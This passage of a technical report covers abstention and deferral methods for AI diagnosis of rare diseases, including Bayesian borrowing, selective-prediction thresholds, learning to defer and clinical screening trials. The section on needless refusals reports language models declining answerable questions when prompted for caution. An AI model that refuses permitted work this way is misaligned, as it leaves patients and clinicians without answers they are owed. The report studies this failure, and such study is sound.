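FDA's *Innovative Designs for Clinical Trials of Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2025), also a draft, covers trials in the small populations affected by rare diseases. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA targets innovative CGT trial designs in draft guidance* lists six designs in the draft, including Bayesian trials and comparisons with patients outside the trial. A third draft, from February 2026, covers treatments for ultra-rare diseases, where an ordinary randomised trial is not feasible. *New Frontier*, a summary by the law firm Arnall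 Golden Gregory, notes that companies may compare treated patients with the disease's natural course but must still show substantial evidence that the treatment works.

### Detecting a conflict

A good borrowing method should rely less on the borrowed data when they disagree with the local data, which statisticians call *prior-data conflict*. A fixed discount is the same whether or not they disagree. If each borrowed patient in the drug example counted for only a quarter of a real one, the misleading prior would give an estimate of 40% instead of 28%, but the well-matched prior would be weakened just as much.

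*Dynamic borrowing* adjusts the discount to the data. One simple version mixes two priors, one from the related diseases and one that is nearly empty. If the related-disease prior starts with weight w, its weight after the new data is

w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that the related-disease prior and the nearly empty one gave to the observed result. For three responses in five, the misleading prior gave a probability of 6.4% and the nearly empty one 16.7%. With equal starting weights, the misleading prior's weight falls from 50% to 28%, and the estimated response rate is 49%. The well-matched prior's weight rises to 65%.

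The adjustment goes in the right direction, but five patients are too few to make it decisive. With the same response rate in 20 patients (12 responses), the misleading prior's weight would fall to 6%. With only five patients, the conflict may also not show up at all. If the true response rate is 60%, there is a 9% chance that at most one of the five responds, which would make the misleading prior look right.

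The result also depends on choices that seem harmless. Using Beta(0.5, 0.5) as the nearly empty prior leaves the misleading prior with a weight of 35% instead of 28%. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) criticises mixture priors for this dependence and proposes a version that needs no such prior. Many other methods exist, and they can differ substantially in how strongly they react to a conflict (*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, 2026).

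Of the two conformal methods, SPI limits the damage when synthetic and real data conflict, because the real scores restrict how far the synthetic data can move the threshold. Fisch and colleagues' method adapts to the few local examples but has no comparable limit when a task is unlike the others. Developers can test any of these methods on a well-documented disease by hiding all but twelve of its patients, borrowing from diseases known to be different, and checking how often the method gives the wrong answer.

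## Selective prediction: when the system should decline to answer

In *selective prediction*, the system answers when its confidence, however it is estimated, exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Developers can set the threshold according to how much harm mistakes would do, or by testing on labelled cases, but testing takes more cases than are available for most rare diseases.

### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

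The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks also gives a rule for when a system in use should answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores zero, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). For example, if a hospital considers the harm of a wrong diagnosis 19 times as large as the benefit of a correct one, it should let the system answer only when the chance of being right is above 95%.

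The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while answering the same share of cases.

Declining often has a downside too. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* points out that the downside is almost zero if a radiologist would have reviewed the scan anyway, but much larger if the patient needs a second scan. If the system loses d points for declining, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (k − d)/(1 + k). With k = 9, the threshold is 90% when there is no penalty for declining and 80% when the penalty is one point.

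A rough probability is often enough, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold it falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where the system should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Chow also showed that an ideal system's error rate can be calculated from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold, so a hospital could work it out without learning any outcomes. But this requires correct probabilities, which nobody can count on for rare diseases.

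Many hospitals would struggle to estimate k. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two alternatives. Developers can cap the error rate among answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise errors.

Writing the penalty into a prompt does not make a language model apply the rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Declining every question would have scored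 zero, so even the enforced rule let through too many overconfident answers.

Asking for a particular confidence level works somewhat better, but the effect depends on the wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models abstained more as the requested threshold rose. However, with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Training has a more lasting effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that penalties stated in prompts did not change how often models abstained, but training with a penalty for wrong answers did, including on medical questions.

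### Reading the curve

Two numbers describe a selective system:

answer rate = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered.

Each threshold gives a selective risk and an answer rate, which most of the literature calls "coverage". Plotting selective risk against the answer rate for every threshold gives a curve. If the system declined cases at random, the curve would be flat, because the remaining cases would contain the same share of errors. If it ordered cases perfectly, it would decline all its errors before any correct answers, so a system with 90% accuracy could reach a selective risk of zero by declining 10% of cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this ideal as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

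Real systems fall between these extremes. In the brain-tumour study, declining 1.8% of scans lowered the error rate by 1.16 percentage points, so the system would have got roughly two in three of the declined scans wrong. That is a very good trade-off, but the study does not report which data the researchers used to choose the threshold, so the result may be too optimistic.

*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports a weaker result in more favourable terms. Accuracy was 93.3% on all cases and at least 95% on the most confident 70%. Declining the other 30 of every 100 cases removed about three of the system's seven errors and withheld about 27 correct answers, while declining 30 at random would have removed two errors. Averaged over all answer rates, selective risk was 6.62%, compared with 6.67% for random declining, so the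 system's uncertainty was almost useless for deciding which cases to decline.

Recalibrating the confidence rarely helps with this. If developers find that a stated 90% means 70% in practice, they can correct the number, but the usual corrections keep the cases ranked in the same order. The curve therefore stays the same, and only the threshold for each point on it changes. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a better curve requires scores that reorder the cases.

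In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) achieved such a reordering by training a separate selector on 8,000 labelled answers from the language model Qwen3-14B. Recalibrating the model's own confidence left its AUROC at 78%, while the selector reached 85%. On trivia questions, the selector raised the answer rate from 20% to 31% and reduced selective risk from 23% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

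The improvement did not carry over well to a second set of questions. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those answers wrong, which scored lower than declining every question. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the automatic grading did not recognise. After a partial human review, the score was too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than declining them all.

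### Certifying a threshold

Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors on labelled cases favours thresholds that did well by chance. The sorting method used in conformal prediction does not solve this, because it relies on the fact that loosening the threshold only adds answers to a set and so never increases errors. Selective risk can rise when the threshold is tightened, since the stricter threshold may remove correct answers and leave the wrong ones.

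Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat every threshold as a hypothesis to test. For selective prediction, their method works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration set, list N candidate thresholds. Choose a, the highest acceptable selective risk, and δ, the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds it.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases that the system would answer (n) and the errors among them (e).
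3. Compute how likely a system with a selective risk of exactly a would be to make e errors or fewer in n answers:

   P = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to e,

   where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n.
4. Certify every threshold for which P is at most δ/N, and use the certified threshold that answers the most cases. If none passes, decline every case.

Dividing δ by N is called the *Bonferroni correction*. If each of ten tests has at most a 0.5% chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 5%.

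With a single threshold and no errors, P is (1 − a)ⁿ, the same as for a clean record. The table shows how many answered cases are needed to certify a selective risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

| Errors among answered cases | Answered cases needed, one threshold | Answered cases needed, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 104 |
| 1 | 93 | 146 |
| 2 | 124 | 182 |

These figures count only answered cases, so a system that answers 40% of its cases needs about 148 labelled ones to produce 59 answers. A good system with a true selective risk of 2% would still pass the test of 59 answers without an error only 30% of the time. A disease with 38 known patients, the Orphanet average, has too few cases for even a flawless system to pass.

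Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer a version that needs fewer examples, *fixed-sequence testing*. Developers start with the strictest threshold, test each one in turn at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple tests, so 59 answers without an error are again enough. But very strict thresholds leave too few answers to pass the test, and a single error among the most confident cases can end the sequence at once. In one experiment, the researchers had 5,000 calibration photos and skipped thresholds with fewer than 25 answers.

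Some related methods limit the share of *all* cases that get a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues warn against confusing this with selective risk, the share of answered cases that are wrong. If a system gives answers for ten of 100 patients and gets five of them wrong, the first share is only 5%, but the selective risk is 50%, which is the figure a doctor who receives an answer needs.

### When all the answers agree and are wrong

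Learn-then-Test is valid for any confidence score, but few thresholds pass its test if the score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In the worst case, the score is the same for both. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied this problem in a system that asks a small language model, Qwen3-8B, each medical question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

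On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, 29% of first rounds were unanimous, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement is 100% in all of these cases, so no threshold on agreement can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

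Wang and colleagues' ProbeGuard framework uses two other signals. The first is whether the eight explanations support each other. A second model compares their conclusions in pairs and estimates whether each implies the other, on the theory that real knowledge leads to the same reason every time. This signal is weak on its own, with an AUROC of 59%.

The second signal comes from a *counter-evidence probe*. The language model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the unanimous answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers the question eight more times with the documents in its prompt, and is instructed to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The *keep rate* is the share of these answers that match the original.

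In one example, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospitals. The probe searched for pneumonia acquired in hospital, and all eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct.

The probe left most wrong answers unchanged. On MedQA, the majority switched away from the original answer in 14.0% of the wrong cases and 4.2% of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, these reversals involved about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones. A reversal is therefore a good reason to decline but a poor reason to switch answers. Combining the two signals gave an AUROC of 69% among unanimous answers.

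The reversals seem to come from the evidence. The challenging instruction without documents reversed no answers, and irrelevant documents reversed 1.0% of wrong answers. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction reversed 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones, nearly the same as the full probe. The probe takes about two minutes per question, which more than doubles the time for a unanimous answer.

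Wang and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set thresholds separately for the unanimous questions and for those where agreement came later, and declined every question that never reached agreement. They tested 20 thresholds in each group, so a threshold passed only if P was at most 0.05/40, or 0.125%. In each of 50 random splits, they calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half. With an error limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate stayed within the limit in every split.

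This limit is not very demanding, since answering every unanimous question would have produced an error rate of only 13.4%. Much of the abstention was due to the small calibration set. An observed error rate of 13.4% on about 370 questions can't rule out a true rate above 15%. Ruling that out at this level of strictness would take more than 4,000 questions. When the researchers added more unanimous questions from the same field to the calibration set, the answer rate rose to 89%. It also became possible to set a limit of 10%, at which the system answered 22% of the questions and got 6.5% of those answers wrong.

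The guarantee covers only questions like those in the calibration set. When Wang and colleagues pooled MedQA with a second benchmark, on which unanimous answers were wrong more often, no threshold passed at any limit they tried. Using the MedQA threshold on harder questions would be worse, because there would be no sign of a problem. If the probe reversed the same shares of wrong and right answers on MedXpertQA as on MedQA, 77% of the unanimous answers it did not reverse would be wrong.

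Within MedQA, the limit applies to the average over all unanimous questions. In emergency medicine, 19% of ProbeGuard's answers were wrong, although this may be due to chance because there were only 42 unanimous questions. Questions about a rare disease would affect the average even less. The study also used multiple-choice questions and models with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, so a modern system's error rates in a clinic could be quite different.

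### Who goes without an answer

A system that takes small samples seriously will decline most often for the groups with the fewest cases. Suppose it starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. If all N earlier patients with some combination of features had the same diagnosis, the probability that the next one does too is

(N + 1)/(N + 2).

For twelve patients this is 93%. With a 95% threshold, the system would decline to diagnose the thirteenth patient even if the first twelve were all alike, and it would keep declining until it had 18 such patients.

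O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that confidence thresholds make a system abstain most often on minorities. In a widely used set of US census records, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer with identical recorded features, compared with 9% of white people. Their classifier decides such cases using data from the broader groups a person belongs to. It abstains only when the data rule out both answers, for example when exactly 50 of 100 people with identical features have the outcome. This gives small groups more answers, but like any method that borrows evidence from larger groups, it assumes that the small groups resemble them.

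Abstention can also make the answers that a disadvantaged group does get less accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest sometimes rose slowly, sometimes hardly changed and in one dataset fell steadily.

In one dataset of chest X-rays, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

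Abstention can lower accuracy in groups where the model is usually wrong. When there are two possible answers, the model is right in about half of its least confident cases. Suppose it is right for 90 of 100 patients in one group, and abstention removes eight right and eight wrong answers. That leaves 82 right and two wrong, so accuracy rises to 98%. In another group, the model is right for only 40 of 100 patients. Removing 20 right and 20 wrong answers leaves 20 right and 40 wrong, so accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model is right more than half the time without it, and lowers it otherwise.

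Abstention worked better with models trained to minimise error in the worst-off group, improving accuracy for every group. But developers can only train models this way if they know in advance which groups matter and have labelled cases from each, so the method can't be used for a disease that nobody has described yet.

Changing the confidence score is easier but less dependable. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three image models on photos of land birds and water birds, with a threshold meant to answer 80% of them. With the usual score, which is the model's lead for its first choice over its second, the least-answered group had an answer rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using only the strength of the first choice cut that gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about two points.

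On a second photo collection, the same change narrowed the gap by at most four points and raised the error rate in the worst-served setting by 5–7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the change with adding random noise to the usual score, which evens out answer rates by making abstention more arbitrary. For one of the three models, adding noise worked at least as well as the change.

Another option is to decline predictions that look unfair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this on census data about income. With ordinary abstention, the share of high earners the system missed differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. Declining the predictions most at risk of unfairness halved the largest gap between groups, to 20 points.

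### Needless refusals

A system can also have a low selective risk because it declines almost everything. At the 85% threshold, the recalibrated model in Terven and colleagues' study answered only two of 2,000 trivia questions, both correctly, so its selective risk was zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, found that language models answer too readily. Asking for more caution in the prompt can make a model decline more of the unanswerable questions, but also more of the answerable ones, as *Dr. No* (2026) found in models that answer questions about images. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a prompt that put caution first raised needless abstention by Gemini 3 Flash from 10% to 86% of 51 test cases.

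Offering a model the option to abstain can make it abstain needlessly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstained more when the list of answers included "Unknown". The abstention rate stayed the same when that word was replaced with a random one, such as "Triangular", so many of these abstentions probably had little to do with doubt about the question.

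Developers can detect the problem by testing the system on cases with enough information as well as cases without it, as the Safe-Psych benchmark did. But a test on only a few rare-disease patients may miss even a serious fault. If six of the twelve known patients had complete records, a system that needlessly declined one complete record in three would still have a 9% chance of answering all six.

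## Learning to defer: which cases should go to an expert

When a system declines a case, someone else usually has to decide it. In selective prediction, the threshold for declining depends only on the system's own confidence, not on how well that person will do. A system that defers should hand over a case only if whoever receives it is likely to do better than the system would.

Suppose a system is 55% sure of its diagnosis for one patient and 75% sure for another, and the specialist has time for only one of them. A selective system would decline the first case. But if that patient's two possible diseases look identical at this stage, the specialist may be right only 60% of the time, so deferring the case would add five percentage points of accuracy. If the specialist would be right about the second patient 98% of the time, deferring that case would add 23 points.

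### The rule and how systems learn it

Let p(x) be the model's chance of being right about a patient with record x, q(x) the expert's chance, and c the cost of asking the expert, as a share of the harm from a wrong answer. The system should defer when

q(x) − c > p(x).

With a deferral penalty of 0.1, it would defer the second patient (0.98 − 0.10 is more than 0.75) and keep the first (0.60 − 0.10 is less than 0.55).

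In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning from data when to defer. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag with the first training objective of this kind that leads to the best possible rule, given enough data.

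Their method needs the correct answer and the expert's answer for each training case. It adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers, as if it were another disease. If asking is free, the quantity to minimise for each case is

−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer).

Training therefore raises the probability of the correct disease in every case, and raises the probability of "defer" in cases that the expert got right. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain record have disease A, 30% have disease B, and the expert diagnoses 80% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the probabilities of A, B and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which makes them 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the highest probability exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. If asking the expert has a cost, the second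 term of the loss, which raises the probability of "defer", gets less weight.

Training a model and its deferral rule together lets a model with limited capacity concentrate on cases that the expert finds hard. But hospitals often can't retrain a model they have bought, so *two-stage* methods leave the model as it is and train only the deferral rule.

### Why rare cases break the comparison

The rule compares two probabilities for the same kind of patient, so developers need to know how often the expert and the model have each been right about such patients. Suppose an expert correctly diagnosed six of eight patients with a rare disease and a model seven of ten. The expert seems better, at 75% against 70%, but the 95% intervals are about 35–97% for the expert and 35–93% for the model. If all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the expert is better is only 57%.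 To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 70%, developers would need results from about 1,250 patients for the expert and as many for the model.

If the expert and the model are that close in accuracy, choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the same records could come from an expert who is right 90% of the time and a model that is right 50% of the time, or the reverse.

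When only twelve patients with a disease are on record, a learned deferral rule has to rely on data from other patients who look similar. A rule trained on a million ordinary cases in which the model usually outperformed the specialist may therefore leave the thirteenth patient to the model, even though the specialist has treated three of the first twelve.

### Learning an expert's strengths from few decisions

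Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to fill in the missing expert records. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a neural network a few of an expert's past decisions, each with the image, the correct label and the expert's label. The network condenses them into a numerical profile of the expert.
2. Use the profile to predict whether the expert would label each of the other training images correctly.
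3. Create an artificial expert label for each image. This is the correct label if the network predicts success, and a random wrong one otherwise.
4. Train the deferral system on the artificial labels.

The researchers tested this on three standard image collections with ten simulated experts. On CIFAR-10, which has photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the combined system was right about 89% of the time with 100 labelled decisions per expert, compared with 76% for the model alone and 82% for the experts alone. On images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with 86 decisions per expert, it reached 93%, compared with 75% for the model and 87% for the experts. The model was deliberately weak, because a strong one would have left little reason to defer.

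These simulated experts were much easier to learn about than real ones. On CIFAR-10, each was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two, so one decision per category would show exactly where an expert errs. A real specialist might be right about six of eight patients with the same disease, so one decision would not be enough. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent errors among the first few decisions can badly degrade the results. Their method also needs the correct label for every training image, and in the tests the system saw 50 past decisions from each expert.

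When the experts knew only two of the ten categories, deferring to them reduced accuracy to 3.6 points below that of the model alone. The system could have avoided this loss by never deferring.

Dang and colleagues developed a method that learns during use, while experts come and go and their accuracy changes. For each case, the system either answers or picks an available expert, and it learns only whether that choice was right. It sometimes chooses at random to learn about options it would otherwise ignore. Under certain assumptions, the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed rule is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of cases, so halving this limit takes eight times as many cases.

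The main test used 100,000 news articles on four topics and three simulated experts, who at first knew two topics each and guessed on the others. The system still picked mostly accurate experts as their knowledge and availability changed. But for the first 400 articles, it chose at random half the time. A hospital that used the same settings for a disease with twelve patients would choose at random for about six of them. It would also need to learn the outcome of every decision, so the method is much better suited to frequent cases with quick feedback.

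### A test with real radiologists

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) say in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that studies in this field usually simulate human readings. They instead used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so they pooled the readings as if one radiologist had made them all.

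The AI alone was correct on 92.0% of findings and the composite radiologist on 91.9%. Ordinary deferral between the two also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding the option of deferring to a radiologist who could see the AI's output raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

Such a large gain is hard to explain. The routing model did equally well when its only input was the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, without the image. It was then a fixed table of who should assess which finding. Radiologists with AI assistance were right 92.3% of the time on average, so such a table could reach 97.5% only if accuracy varied a lot between findings. In that case, ordinary deferral should probably have helped too, but Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset.

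In two larger collections, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the radiologists, by 1.3 and 4.0 points. The human readings there were real, but the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings. The 97.5% result is therefore promising but needs repeating, ideally with individual radiologists, because pooling hides the differences between them that deferral is meant to exploit.

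### Limited time and several specialists

With several experts, the simple rule is to send each case to whoever is most likely to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than the others, that analyst will get every deferred case. It would be better to give that analyst only the cases the others would probably get wrong.

Suppose two specialists can each take one patient. Specialist A would be right about the first patient 95% of the time and about the second 90% of the time. For specialist B, the figures are 90% and 50%. If A takes the first patient, the expected number of correct diagnoses is 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. If A takes the second, it is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, even though A is better with both patients. In general, the hospital should maximise

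Σ_i Σ_j a_ij × q_ij,

where q_ij is the chance that decision-maker j (a specialist or the model) is right about case i, and a_ij is 1 if j gets the case and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to one decision-maker, and no specialist gets more cases than they have time for. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets these limits separately for each expert and each period, such as a working day, because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be impossible on a particular Monday. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing such methods on bank fraud, also varies how many of its simulated analysts are absent.

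A system can also defer only parts of an image. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical scans and can send different pixels to different experts. Its training objective spreads the work among them. The system improved the outlines most in small, faint and ambiguous regions. The tests used synthetic experts and existing clinician annotations, and training the system still requires expert annotations.

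All these methods depend on estimates of q_ij, which are very noisy for rare diseases. If a hospital with little specialist time defers only the cases with the largest estimated benefit, these will include many whose estimates are too high by chance. The hospital could instead reserve a few appointments for cases flagged by a detector of unfamiliar inputs, whatever their estimated benefit.

### When no expert has seen the disease

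The deferral rule identifies the better of two decision-makers, but neither may be good enough. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a correct diagnosis earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the specialist 70%, their expected scores are −3 and −2. Deferring is better than letting the model answer, but leaving the diagnosis open for now is better still if it loses only one point.

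A specialist who has never seen the disease can still help, because they can examine the patient, order a gene test or look for a similar patient at another hospital. The relevant q is the specialist's chance of being right after these steps. Experiments in which experts only label the image given to the model don't measure this, so they may underestimate the value of deferring unfamiliar cases.

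The hospital also has to choose a specialist without any record on the disease. It can go by their results with related diseases, which is another form of borrowed evidence and fails if the new disease is unlike the others. For such cases, a fixed rule is easier to justify than a learned one. For example, every unfamiliar case with kidney symptoms could go to the kidney specialist, with a note that nobody there has seen the condition before. (How specialists respond to such handovers is the subject of the next section.)

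### CoDoC and the value of different mistakes

The best-known medical deferral system is CoDoC, which researchers at Google, DeepMind and partner institutions published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes how it works. CoDoC takes only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic AI as input. It uses past cases with a known diagnosis to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each score, and it defers to a clinician at the scores where clinicians did better.

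With few past cases, many score ranges for deferral look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that each case also counts towards nearby scores. This made almost no difference when there were plenty of cases, but it improved results on a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning. On that dataset's test cases, CoDoC and the radiologists both detected 96.7% of cancers, but CoDoC reduced false alarms from 155 to 91 per 1,000 women without cancer. However, the test set had only about 30 cancers, and detecting 29 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 83% to nearly 100%.

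The UK test was much larger, with 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred only some cases to this process, false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, and the share of cancers detected stayed about the same. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Deferral works only if the AI and the clinicians make different mistakes. In a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis systems but not the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then let it learn from the test cases themselves and use up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on those two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores alone would have helped much. In liver disease, by contrast, *CT-based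 artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were clearly better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring. A system that chose between them needed a radiologist's assessment in only 8–26% of cases.

CoDoC is particularly weak on rare diseases because it treats all cases with the same score alike. If the AI confidently scores a rare tumour as normal, CoDoC handles it like the thousands of healthy cases with that score. All the CoDoC tests used past cases, and the researchers call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of screening.

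### Prospective trials in breast cancer screening

The large prospective studies of 2025 and 2026 tested a simpler form of routing, in which the AI estimates how suspicious each mammogram looks but not how well a radiologist would read it.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 460,000 women screened at 12 German sites. The AI marked some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they passed over a very suspicious one, but radiologists still read every image. With AI support, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so part of the difference may have other causes, although the researchers adjusted for the ones they had identified.

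In the AI group, the AI marked 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or about one in 7,700. The AI's warnings led to the detection of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the mammograms marked as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%. These figures do not include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

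*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of this kind of automation with 31,301 women. Each woman's images went through both standard double reading and a process in which the AI cleared low-risk images without a radiologist. The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test for ruling out a meaningful increase in recalls.

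A Swedish trial provides better evidence about missed cancers, because it randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI and counted *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each image and marked suspicious areas. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove a reduction.

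Thresholds may need adjusting when a system goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, in which the AI did not affect patients' care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's thresholds.

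Such trials are feasible because screening finds breast cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a trial the size of the Spanish one would include about three people with the disease, and one the size of the German study would include only about 46.

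## How experts decide after the AI advises or abstains

Most tests of deferral are simulations. Researchers collect answers to the same cases from the AI and from experts working without it, then use the expert's answer whenever the system defers. This assumes that experts decide deferred cases as they would have without the AI. CoDoC's results in the previous section depend on this assumption.

Developers need to know how well people decide after seeing the AI's message, because a system that relies on a wrong estimate can defer the wrong cases. Suppose only accuracy matters, and an AI has a 58% chance of being right about a patient while a specialist working alone has a 62% chance. The system should defer. But if the deferral itself lowers the specialist's chance to 55%, the AI should answer.

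### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, and a patient can have any combination of them. For each case, clinicians therefore decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

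The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that replaced incorrect scores with "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so this was a nearly ideal abstention system. It withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and only about three of those 28 were correct.

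The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly worse on all three measures. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When the AI withheld its advice, unnecessary treatments fell back to the level seen without AI, but missed treatments stayed significantly higher. For every 100 needed treatments on which the AI abstained, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. Their accuracy was 55% when the AI abstained and 62% without AI, a difference small enough to be chance.

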